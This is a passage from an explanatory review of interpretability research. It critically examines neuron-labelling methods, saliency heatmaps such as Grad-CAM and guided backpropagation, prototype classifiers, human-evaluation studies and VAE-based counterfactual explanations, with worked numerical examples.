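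The two methods based on large language models did no better overall than CLIP-Dissect or INVERT. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to labels that were often too specific and varied more in quality from unit to unit. MAIA was also expensive, at about $65 to label the 100 ResNet units and $116 for the others, while having people evaluate 100 labels cost $72. The researchers had to repeat some MAIA runs that ended without a description. The tests used GPT-4o for MAIA and a small Llama model for Describe-and-Dissect, and newer models might do better.

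The lead of Linear Explanations is less certain than its consistency suggests. With the same prior for every image, it beat the runner-up by .021 on ResNet and .028 on the transformer, while the standard errors of the individual averages were between .011 and .018. Its lead was larger with the SigLIP prior, but part of that advantage may come from using SigLIP twice, since the method also used it to choose labels. The researchers who ran the study include the inventors of Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect, though they also helped develop Describe-and-Dissect, which came last on the transformer.

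All the correlations are low. At the best average, .238, the label accounts for about 6% of the variation in a unit's activation. Remaining rater errors lower the figure somewhat, but for many units, a single concept is a poor summary. Longer explanations did better in an automated test that used SigLIP instead of raters. On the transformer, Linear Explanations scored .349 with an average of about two concepts and .297 with one.

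The automated test ranked the five methods in much the same order as people did, which Oikarinen and colleagues take as a sign that the test is reliable. The agreement is most informative where SigLIP did not also supply the prior. In that case, the two orders were identical on the transformer, but on ResNet, Describe-and-Dissect ranked fourth in the automated test and second among human raters. *DUNE* (2026), a method for disentangling polysemantic units, uses a similar test with a newer version of SigLIP and no human raters.

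### A record for every unit

A label that predicts when a unit is active may not describe what the unit does to the output. In a recent preprint, *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) combine labels with experiments on this question. They store their measurements of each unit in a record called a Manifestation Unit, which contains the unit's name, associated concepts, the units it correlates with, some statistics, and settings for interventions. When a user asks "What does dimension 63 encode?", a search program finds the relevant records, and Qwen3-8B, a small language model, writes an answer from them.

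One of the networks is a VAE trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling". Chouman and colleagues call it a β-VAE, but they set β to 1, which makes it an ordinary VAE. Its code has 512 channels, each a 32 × 32 grid of numbers, and they treat the average of each grid as one latent dimension. For each dimension, they compute its correlation with every attribute over 1,000 images and store the five strongest.

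According to its record, dimension 63 "primarily encodes 'Wearing_Lipstick'", with a correlation of 0.303, so the attribute accounts for about 9% of the variation in the dimension. The record also lists 156 other dimensions whose correlation with dimension 63 is above 0.9. Of the 130,816 pairs of dimensions, 73,243 (56%) are correlated more strongly than 0.7 in either direction. Dimension 63 is therefore hardly a separate control for lipstick. It may well follow something associated with lipstick in these photographs, such as gender or lighting, and the label can only be one of the 40 listed attributes.

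The other network is a small CNN with 224 filters in three layers, trained on CIFAR-10, which contains tiny photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. For each filter f, Chouman and colleagues compute the average activation for every class, divide by the sum over classes to get shares p_f, and define the filter's selectivity for class c as

s(f, c) = 1 − H(p_f) / log 10

where H is the entropy of the shares. The right-hand side does not depend on c. If a filter responds equally to dogs and cats and to nothing else, the formula gives 0.70 for dogs, for cats and for aeroplanes. It measures how concentrated a filter's responses are but cannot say on which class. The software must have used something else, since the record for filter 81 in the third layer gives 0.92 for dog and 0.31 for cat. The class averages would have been enough for a ranking, but the paper does not explain where these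 values come from.

Filters get a class label even when they hardly distinguish between classes. Filter 0 in the first layer has an average activation of 0.154 for cars, 0.142 for frogs and 0.138 for lorries. Its record contains a description of it as a general-purpose detector of simple features, but also advice to amplify it "to enhance automobile/frog detection".

### Multiplying filters by fifty

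Chouman and colleagues first tested the CNN's labels by amplifying filters to switch its prediction from one class to another. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes, such as cat to lorry, they retrieved eight filters whose strongest association was the target class and multiplied their activations by 30, 50 or 70. A trial succeeded if the prediction switched to the target and the target's probability rose by more than 0.1. This happened in 76.3% of the 270 trials, compared with 6.7% for eight random filters. Success fell to 58.9% when they ranked filters by selectivity without requiring the target to be each filter's strongest association. Before they added that requirement, trying to change a prediction from dog to cat sometimes raised the probability of dog, because filter 81 responds to both.

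The multiplier suggested in the records for ordinary use is 1.5, but the experiment used multipliers 20 to 47 times as large. For example, the highest activation recorded for filter 0 is 0.31. Multiplied by 50, it becomes 15.5, a value the later layers had never received. The success rate rose from 44% at a multiplier of 10 to about 80% at 70 and above, and Chouman and colleagues report no results for 1.5. Geirhos and colleagues had used similarly unnatural activations to make a visualization unrelated to a unit's normal behaviour, so it is risky to infer from such values what the filters do when the network classifies an ordinary photograph.

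The random filters show that amplification alone does not produce the target class. They are a weak control, however, because eight random filters usually favour different classes, while the retrieved ones all favour the same class. Both conditions used the same number of filters and the same multipliers, but apparently did not match the filters' layers or activation strengths. A better control would amplify filters that all favour the same third class.

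A second experiment avoided extreme values. Chouman and colleagues took photographs that the network classified correctly and set the eight filters associated with the right class to zero, a value that ReLU filters often output anyway. Accuracy fell by 38.3 percentage points, from 100% to 61.7%, compared with 3.6 points when they zeroed random filters. For deer, the two drops differed by only 4.7 points. This is better evidence that the network normally uses the retrieved filters. Part of the difference may still arise because filters associated with a class are by definition more active on its photographs, so zeroing them removes more signal. Neither experiment tests whether a filter's label is right, since a filter that detects fur could be labelled "dog" and pass both.

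The evidence for the VAE labels is much weaker. To make a face smile, the system shifts the three dimensions most strongly correlated with "smiling" by two standard deviations each. In 17 attempts at such edits, people rated how well the result matched the request at 2.12 out of 5 on average. They judged that the person's identity was preserved 94% of the time, but they also saw little change, rating its visibility at 2.35 out of 5 on average. Chouman and colleagues blame the decoder's poor image quality and point out that requests for a smile always retrieved the same dimensions, but a lookup in a fixed table would do that whether or not the dimensions controlled smiling. The researchers did not shift random dimensions for comparison, so the weak effect could equally mean that the correlations identified the wrong dimensions.

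### Answers checked against the records

Chouman and colleagues also used 50 questions per network to test how well the system finds the right records. When it retrieved five items per question, 89.6% were relevant for the VAE and 96.8% for the CNN. A standard keyword search combined with semantic search over the same statistics reached 18.0% and 20.4%.

The correct answers came from the records themselves. For "Which dimensions relate to smiling?", a program counted as correct every dimension with "smiling" among its stored associations, even if the association arose by chance in the 1,000 photographs. The measure of factual accuracy has the same limit, because it checks whether the numbers in an answer match those in the record. A system could therefore score perfectly on both measures even if all its records were wrong.

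Chouman and colleagues reply that the competing methods searched the same statistics and did badly, so the comparison shows the benefit of organised records. This is a fair defence of their claim about retrieval, though 20 of the 50 questions named a particular unit, and a program can answer those by looking up the unit's number. Questions with a single correct unit averaged 95% for the VAE and 100% for the CNN, even though the paper's formula limits their score to 20% when the system retrieves five units. The system stores up to five short texts about each filter, so the scores probably count texts instead of units.

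### Experts, beginners and a rating for faithfulness

Finally, 15 people with different levels of expertise held or read conversations of five turns with the system and rated the answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. There were 315 evaluations for the VAE and 297 for the CNN. The averages for some of the qualities were:

| Network and quality | Beginners | Intermediate | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
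| VAE, faithfulness | 4.19 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| VAE, correctness | 4.29 | 4.23 | 3.63 |
| VAE, trustworthiness | 4.16 | 3.98 | 3.55 |
| VAE, all seven | 4.17 | 4.11 | 3.76 |
| CNN, faithfulness | 4.33 | 3.96 | 3.90 |
| CNN, correctness | 4.45 | 3.99 | 3.72 |
| CNN, trustworthiness | 4.43 | 3.87 | 3.60 |
| CNN, all seven | 4.40 | 4.00 | 3.75 |

Experts gave the lowest average ratings for every quality on both networks. Chouman and colleagues see this as appropriate scepticism. It may be, but with nine raters for each network, a few strict raters could produce the same gap.

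The raters agreed with one another about as much as they would have by chance (Krippendorff's α, which is 0 for chance agreement, averaged 0.02 for the VAE and −0.01 for the CNN). Chouman and colleagues attribute this to the experts' stricter standards and stress that two raters' scores were within one point of each other 78% of the time for the VAE and 76% for the CNN. But most scores were high, so two raters' scores would often be that close by chance. Raters who ignored the answers and gave a 5 35% of the time, a 4 40%, a 3 20% and a 2 5% would average 4.05, give identical scores 32.5% of the time and be within one point of each other 78.5% of the time. The actual figures for the VAE were 4.01, 32.1% and 78.4%. The ratings therefore provide almost no evidence that people could tell the better answers from the worse ones.

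To rate faithfulness, raters had to judge whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's behaviour. A rater who reads that dimension 63 encodes lipstick, with a correlation of 0.303, cannot see the dimension's activations or the effect of changing it. At best, the rater can check that the answer agrees with the retrieved statistics. Chouman and colleagues call this response faithfulness and distinguish it from causal faithfulness, which they tested by intervention. Otherwise, the rater has to rely on fluency, precise numbers and whether the claim sounds likely, all of which make an explanation plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Beginners, who have the least basis for judging, gave the highest ratings.

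Chouman and colleagues could measure how much the ratings depend on the network by adding a control condition in which the records are shuffled among the units. A question about dimension 63, for example, would then get a fluent answer with real statistics from dimension 301. If raters still gave these answers about 4 out of 5 for faithfulness, the original ratings would not be evidence that the labels are true.

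## Heatmaps and matched image parts that explain a classification

Researchers often use heatmaps to explain a single decision, such as why a network classified a particular photograph as a dog, whereas verbal labels describe the network's units. Many heatmaps start from the gradient of the class score.

### Gradient maps and guided backpropagation

Let S be the network's score for "dog" before softmax, and let xᵢ be the brightness of pixel i. If every pixel changes by a small amount δᵢ, the new score is approximately

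S(x + δ) ≈ S(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

The plain gradient map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced in 2013, shows the size of gᵢ at every pixel. If gᵢ is 0.3, brightening pixel i by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.03.

A gradient heatmap accurately shows how tiny changes to the picture affect the score, but people usually want to know what would happen if a whole part of the picture were missing. Suppose the score is S = min(v, 1), where v is the strength of a feature, and v is 2 in a photograph. A small change in v doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero and the map is blank. Yet removing the feature would lower the score from 1 to 0.

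Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues proposed in 2014, produces much cleaner pictures by changing how the gradient passes backwards through each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation passes the gradient on wherever the neuron's input was positive and replaces it with zero elsewhere. Guided backpropagation also replaces every negative gradient with zero. For four neurons, the difference looks like this:

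| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient from the layer above | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Passed on by ordinary backpropagation | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Passed on by guided backpropagation | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Neuron 3 is active and lowers the score for "dog", but guided backpropagation leaves it out. The method drops such negative contributions at every layer, so they no longer cancel positive ones, and the result often resembles a drawing of the object's outlines. This result is no longer the gradient of the dog score, so the approximation above does not apply.

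### Grad-CAM with two channels

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju and colleagues, 2017) works with the channels of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. For each channel k, it averages the gradient over all Z positions to get a weight, and then adds up the weighted feature maps:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ  map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Here Aᵏᵢⱼ is the activation of channel k at position (i, j). Suppose the layer has four positions and two channels, one for snouts and one for fur. The weights are 0.5 and 0.3 for "dog", and −0.4 and 0.3 for "cat".

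| Position | Snout channel | Fur channel | Dog map | Cat map before ReLU | Cat map after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 1.3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sum | | | 4.8 | −0.6 | 1.5 |

Some networks, including ResNet-50, average each channel over all positions and then take a weighted sum for each class. In these networks, the values before the ReLU add up to the class score, apart from a constant. The dog map therefore shows where the whole score of 4.8 came from. The cat map is misleading because the ReLU hides 2.1 points of evidence against "cat". A viewer sees highlighted fur, which seems a fair reason to say "cat", although the network's score for "cat" is negative.

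In networks with more layers after the last convolution, the gradient can vary between positions. If it is 1 at the dog's head and −1 at its tail, the channel gets a weight of zero and disappears from the map. The locations are also approximate. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has 7 × 7 positions, so Grad-CAM enlarges each value to cover a square 32 pixels wide. The value may depend on pixels far outside that square.

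### BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree

Some researchers build classifiers that are easier to follow, instead of adding a heatmap to a finished network. BagNet (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) limits each position of its last layer to a patch of at most 33 × 33 pixels. The network scores every patch for every class and chooses the class with the highest total. Its heatmap for "dog" consists of these patch scores, so each value depends only on the pixels in its patch. But the heatmap does not show which features of the patch counted as evidence.

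ProtoPNet (Chen and colleagues, 2019) justifies a class by comparing parts of the image with *prototypes*, which are small pieces of training photographs. A convolutional network turns each position of the image into a vector. For each prototype, ProtoPNet finds the position whose vector is closest and converts the distance d into a similarity:

similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where ε is a tiny number, as in LRP. A squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. The class score is a weighted sum of the similarities, so a species with these two prototypes and weights of 1 would score 3.1. During training, the method repeatedly replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same class. There is then a real piece of a photograph to show, and the explanation takes the form "this wing looks like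 that wing".

ProtoTree (Nauta and colleagues, 2021) arranges prototypes in a decision tree. At each node, it finds the image position closest to the prototype, at distance d, and uses e^(−d) as the probability that the prototype is present. A distance of 0.2 gives a probability of 0.82. During training, the tree follows both branches in proportion to these probabilities, but an explanation can show just the more likely branch at each node until it reaches a species.

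The sums and branches are part of the model's real computation, so in that respect these explanations are faithful. The claim that one image part "looks like" another is less reliable, because it means that two vectors are close, which could be due to a colour or a blur that a person would not notice. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Hoffmann and colleagues which found that similarity in ProtoPNet does not correspond to similarity in meaning, and that someone can exploit the mismatch.

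### Scrambling the weights

Many heatmaps for an image of a dog highlight the dog, but so would an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test to tell the two apart. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the new heatmap with the original at each stage. A network with random weights can't recognise dogs, so a heatmap that explains the recognition should change.

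Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the model's layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, hardly changed when the higher layers were randomized. Their maps stopped resembling the originals only once the lowest layers were randomized too. Methods that multiply the gradient by the image fell in between. Their maps ranked the pixels differently by importance after randomization, but still showed the object's outline because the image itself contains it.

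Guided backpropagation's failure makes sense. The lower layers detect edges, and once the method has discarded all negative gradients, what reaches the pixels depends largely on which edge detectors were active and little on the dog score.

Passing the test does not prove that a map is faithful. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a method can pass by producing random noise, since two maps of unrelated noise are as different as any two maps can be. They also object that the test can penalise a correct explanation, because scrambling from the top down leaves the activations in the lower layers unchanged. If one channel has an activation of 10 at the dog's head and all the others are around 0.1, the first channel will probably still dominate the output when its weight is random. A correct explanation of the scrambled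 network should then highlight the dog's head too, but the test penalises that map for being similar to the original.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods, and note that its rankings disagree with those of tests that delete pixels. Several of them helped invent LRP, the backward method described earlier for text, and had reason to object to a test on which methods like it tend to do badly. Their objection is still sound, but it limits how much a map *should* change and does not fully justify guided backpropagation. A map that stays nearly the same while the class scores become meaningless cannot explain what distinguishes one class from another.

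### Predicting the network from examples

A faithful map may still not help the person looking at it. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues tested this with LRP maps and a forward simulation task in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). They asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a CNN would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each prediction, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's results: six correct classifications, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples. Nobody saw a heatmap for the photograph they were making a prediction about, which addressed Jacovi and Goldberg's worry that the map could give away the answer in such tests.

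Participants who saw heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). Over 14 photographs, that is less than one extra correct answer per participant. Showing the network's numerical scores for the examples made no significant difference.

For each animal, the test contained three correct detections, two misses and two false alarms. The network therefore answered "yes" for ten of the 14 photographs, and a participant who always predicted "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants could not know how often the network answered "yes", but the 71% baseline suggests how little they had learned about it. They expected the network to be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in 42.9%. Their predictions were right for 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the misses.

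The maps did change what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 84% of the heatmap group's answers were parts that a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% in the group without maps, which more often mentioned the background and colours. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that heatmaps may draw attention away from properties such as contrast, which can affect the network but have no single location in the picture. Heatmaps also help little with misses, because they cannot highlight something the network failed to find.

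Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a similar design with 1,150 participants and several kinds of heatmap. Participants studied a classifier's answers with or without heatmaps, then predicted its answers for new photographs shown without heatmaps. The heatmaps helped when the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, and when it had learned differences between leaves that were unfamiliar to participants. They did not help with a pair of ImageNet classes where participants had to anticipate the classifier's mistakes.

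A likely reason is that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. A viewer can guess the network's rule at once if the map highlights the snow behind a wolf, but learns very little if it highlights a fox's face for both right and wrong answers. Heatmaps were thus most useful when the network relied on an unexpected part of the image, which is also when a person judging them by plausibility would be most likely to reject them.

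### Good metrics, worse predictions

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME on automated scores, approval and usefulness. The final analysis covered 166 graduates in information or communication technology, each of whom saw only one kind of map. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with heatmaps, estimated how often ResNet-50 classifies images of that class correctly, and then predicted which of six more photographs it would get right.

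| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimating the class's accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | .127 | .069 | .128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | .901 | .850 | .874 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box | .39 | .44 | .41 |

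*Deletion* measures how far the class probability falls as pixels are blackened in the order given by the map. *Insertion* starts from a blurred photograph and restores the pixels in the same order. Guided backpropagation came first on four of seven automated scores, but participants who saw Grad-CAM made the best estimates. Their estimates were significantly better than those of the guided backpropagation group for the accuracy of a class (p = .03), but not for single photographs. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between any of the groups, so ratings alone would not have shown that Grad-CAM was more useful.

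Kares and colleagues had predicted in their preregistration that guided backpropagation would do best with people too. Its excellent deletion score is odd given the randomisation test. The score may be high because blackening pixels along an object's edges damages the photograph in a way unlike any in the network's training data. The probability would then collapse whether or not the network had relied on those edges. Scoring an ordinary edge detector on deletion would show how much of the advantage comes from this effect.

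The seven scores did not agree either. The two that measure how concise a map is rank the three methods in opposite orders. Kares and colleagues treat a low sparseness score as concise, but the software they used to calculate it computes a Gini index, which is apparently high when a map concentrates on a few pixels. If so, guided backpropagation led on five scores instead of four, and some of the relations with human accuracy that they call counterintuitive would be expected. Other results would still be surprising. For example, among people who saw guided backpropagation, maps with better values for monotonicity, another measure of faithfulness, were associated with worse estimates.

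Every group in this study saw heatmaps, so the results rank the three methods but don't show whether any of them helped. ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. If the photographs in the study were typical, someone who marked every classification as correct would have been wrong about 25% of the time, well below the best group's error rate of 37%.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

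HIVE tested whether explanations help people notice a network's mistakes. Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each, 950 people in all, on Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The photographs showed birds of 200 species or, for the two heatmap methods, objects from ImageNet. The main tasks left out the names of the predicted classes, so that participants had to rely on the explanations instead of their own knowledge of birds.

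In the *agreement* task, participants saw the explanation for one prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the *distinction* task, they saw explanations for four classes and tried to pick the correct one, with a 25% chance of guessing right.

| Photographs and method | Right predictions judged right | Wrong predictions judged right | Correct class found, network right | Correct class found, network wrong |
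|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

On average, participants accepted 60% of the wrong predictions and 71% of the right ones. For ProtoTree on birds and BagNet on ImageNet, the gap was only two or three percentage points. When the network was wrong, participants identified the correct class about as often as they would have by guessing.

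Kim and colleagues attribute people's acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations produce trust. Their results show that people could not tell good predictions from bad ones, but not that the explanations caused the trust, because no group judged predictions with a meaningless explanation, such as a random heatmap. In Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's study of text classifiers, people who saw random words also tended to accept the predicted class. Some of the 60% may therefore come from a general tendency to believe a computer.

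BagNet's heatmaps are a rare case of explanations known to be faithful, because the network chooses the class whose heatmap has the largest sum. Participants only had to pick the reddest of four maps to name the network's answer. They did so for 50.4% of the birds it classified correctly and 30.0% of those it got wrong. The maps for the top classes looked too much alike, which shows that people can't always read a network's decision from a faithful explanation.

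For the prototype models, participants rated how similar each prototype was to the matched part of the photograph. The correlation between their ratings and the model's was 0.06 for ProtoTree. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues compared ranks and found no significant relation in either task. Judging from the reported p-values, each comparison used only about ten points, too few to rule out a moderate relation. The study also simplified both models' explanations because the full versions had overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Participants saw ProtoPNet's matches without most of the scores and weights, and made only the last two decisions of a ProtoTree with 511 nodes. The full explanations are the faithful ones, but they would presumably have been harder to use.

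People still wanted explanations. Participants said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving.

### "Why this?" and "why this rather than that?"

In HIVE's distinction task, people chose between classes, but each heatmap explained one class on its own. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that such mismatches are common because nobody states which question a heatmap is meant to answer. Their taxonomy separates "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and questions about a narrow class from questions about a group, such as "Why dog?".

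In the two-channel example, Grad-CAM can explain "dog rather than cat" by using the gradient of the dog score minus the cat score. The weights become 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9 for the snout channel and 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 for the fur channel. The new map has the values 3.6 and 1.8 on the left and zero on the right. Fur appears in the first map because it raises the dog score, but it disappears from the new map because it raises the cat score equally. Someone who used the first map to explain "dog rather than cat" would wrongly conclude that the fur ruled out a cat.

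Elisha and colleagues propose four automated scores to go with the taxonomy. The one for two classes takes a map that explains why the network prefers class B to class A, blackens the most highlighted 10% of the pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and summarises

f_A(masked image) − f_B(masked image)

over all the steps, where f is the probability after softmax. If the map found what distinguishes B from A, removing it should move probability from B to A. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 22.6 and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph, scored 13.5. The best score, 25.1, went to Iterated Integrated Attributions, which extends the path through several layers of the network and also led on the other three scores.

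Three of the four researchers had helped to develop the winning method. It ranked only third on CDROP, an older score for contrasts between classes, and the researchers take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed. That argument assumes that their method is the best, which the scores were meant to test. They also infer from the higher group scores that groups are easier to explain than single classes, but the formulas average over different numbers of classes and do not share a scale.

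The taxonomy is useful regardless of the rankings, because a heatmap can be faithful only as an answer to a specific question. The paper presents the approach as starting from what users want to know, but all four scores measure how masking affects the network. People given the contrastive map might tell four bird species apart better than HIVE's participants did, but this remains to be tested.

### A score trained on preferences

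Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, built PASTA, a system that turns human approval of explanations into an automated score. They started with 24 trained annotators and 1,000 photographs from four datasets. The study covers 20 explanation methods, 14 that produce heatmaps and six that list concepts, applied to seven classifiers. Five people rated each explanation on each of six questions, giving about 633,000 ratings. They rated whether the explanation matched how they would explain the class, whether it could be trusted, whether it was easy to understand, whether people of any background could understand it, and how much it changed when the photograph was altered mildly or strongly.

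Annotators generally preferred heatmaps to lists of concepts. To predict such ratings, PASTA lays the heatmap over the photograph, turns the result into a vector with a model such as CLIP or SigLIP, and adds the class label. It then passes both to a small network trained on the most common of the five ratings. The photographs and the explanation methods in the test set did not appear in training.

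The rank correlation between the score and people's ratings of whether the explanation matched their own was 0.50. A single annotator's correlation was 0.84, but this is probably inflated because the annotator's own vote seems to have helped determine the most common rating. For ease of understanding, the correlation was 0.25 for the score and 0.72 for an annotator.

The 2024 preprint of *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* adds a comparison with an earlier benchmark built on human expectations. Guided backpropagation came last on both. Its PASTA score was 1.8 out of 5, compared with 3.1 to 3.2 for Grad-CAM and RISE. The preprint calls the rankings consistent, but Grad-CAM and RISE changed places between the two benchmarks. RISE masks random parts of the photograph and combines the masks according to the class score the photograph receives under each one.

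### Whether the score measures anything but plausibility

The PASTA score is computed from a photograph, a heatmap and a class label, so its only information about the classifier is what the heatmap contains. In the earlier example, one network recognises dogs by the snout and the other by a watermark. If both classify the photograph as a dog and both are given the same heatmap highlighting the snout, PASTA must score the two explanations equally, although the heatmap is correct only for the first network. The score therefore can't measure faithfulness directly, although it could correlate with it.

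The annotators did not know how the classifier had reached its answer either, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to asking people about faithfulness applies to the ratings of trust. The ratings may also depend on how the map is displayed. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) showed people Grad-CAM maps as colours, contour lines or a simple mask, and asked whether each map fitted the object in the photograph. The choice of display changed the answers, and people were more tolerant of maps that covered too much than too little. Kazmierczak and colleagues likewise noticed that their score favours large heatmaps.

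They argue that a faithful explanation is of little use if nobody can understand it, and that user studies are expensive and hard to reproduce. They therefore say researchers should plot the PASTA score against a separate measure of faithfulness and look for explanations that do well on both. They do not claim that the PASTA score itself measures faithfulness. Keeping the two measures separate is close to Herman's proposal to keep the user's preferences as a separate, visible term. Their defence is reasonable as long as people use both measures.

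When PASTA picked the most likeable of the available heatmaps for each photograph, the average faithfulness correlation was 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all the methods together. This is one of two pieces of evidence offered that heatmaps can be both likeable and faithful. However, both values are so close to zero that the comparison reveals little about whether choosing likeable heatmaps reduces faithfulness. It would also be fairer to compare PASTA's choices with the most faithful method than with the average.

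The other experiment modified RISE, which normally weights each mask by the class score S_proba. The new weight was

w = λ · S_PASTA + (1 − λ) · S_proba

so that λ = 0 gives the original method and λ = 1 considers human preference alone. The paper prints the results for two photographs:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a home or hotel: faithfulness | 0.098 | 0.087 | 0.033 |
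| Photograph of a home or hotel: PASTA score | 4.13 | 4.19 | 4.32 |
| Renaissance building: faithfulness | 0.069 | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| Renaissance building: PASTA score | 2.82 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

With preference alone, the first map gained 0.19 points of approval but lost two thirds of its faithfulness. Kazmierczak and colleagues observe that it began to "hallucinate zones of interest" while leaving out others. The second map became more likeable and lost almost no faithfulness. Herman had assumed that giving people more of what they like makes explanations less faithful, which happened in one of these two cases. Repeating the experiment on all 1,000 photographs, with the new maps rated by people rather than by the score used to produce them, would show how often approval rises while faithfulness falls.

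## Altered images that show what would change a classifier's decision

A heatmap can highlight a dog's head, but it cannot show whether the classifier responded to the shape of the ears or the colour of the fur. A counterfactual image can test this. If the classifier's answer switches from "dog" to "cat" when the ears are made pointed and nothing else changes, the shape of the ears affected the decision.

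An altered image must differ from the original in a limited and visible way to explain a classifier's decision. If the original is a photograph of a dog, a photograph of a cat would change the answer to "cat", but it would differ in too many ways to show which ones mattered. An adversarial example changes the answer with noise too faint to see. Researchers therefore alter the image with a generative model, which has learned what realistic images look like, so the explanation depends on that model as well as on the classifier.

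### A latent code in two parts

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, explained a classifier with a VAE whose code has two parts. The dimensions in α should influence the classifier's answer Y, and those in β should describe everything else about the image. The classifier stays fixed and only has to supply class probabilities and their gradients. Training adjusts the VAE to maximise

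I(α; Y) + λ · D

Here D is the evidence lower bound, the usual VAE objective, and λ sets its weight. It keeps the decoded images close to the data. I(α; Y) is the mutual information between α and the classifier's answer to the decoded image:

I(α; Y) = H(Y) − E[H(Y | α)]

This is how much knowing α reduces the uncertainty about the answer, with the effects of β averaged out. Suppose a classifier answers "3" and "8" equally often, so H(Y) is 0.69 nats. If the probability of "8" is 0.1 when α is low and 0.9 when α is high, and the two cases are equally common, the remaining uncertainty is 0.33 nats and the mutual information is 0.37 nats. A dimension that changes only stroke thickness leaves the probability at 0.5 and scores 0.

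Mutual information normally measures association, not influence. If most photographs of wolves contain snow, snow predicts the answer "wolf" even if the classifier ignores it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues therefore start from *information flow*, a causal measure that replaces p(y | α) with p(y | do(α)), the probability of an answer when someone sets α rather than observing it. In their model, the two probabilities are equal because the VAE draws α at random, independently of β, and nothing else affects both α and the answer. In this respect, α resembles the treatment in a randomised trial. The information flow from α to Y therefore equals their mutual information.

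O'Shaughnessy and colleagues point out that the causal reading depends on these modelling choices. It also covers everything the decoder draws when α changes. If the decoder always drew snow with a wolf, one dimension would control both. Changing that dimension would affect the classifier's answer, but nobody could tell from the effect whether the classifier used the animal or the snow.

### Threes, eights and clothes

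Their main example is a CNN that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s. To choose the number of dimensions, they started with all dimensions in β and added more until D stopped improving. They then moved dimensions to α one at a time, raising λ to restore image quality, until the mutual information levelled off. This left one dimension in α and seven in β, with λ = 0.05.

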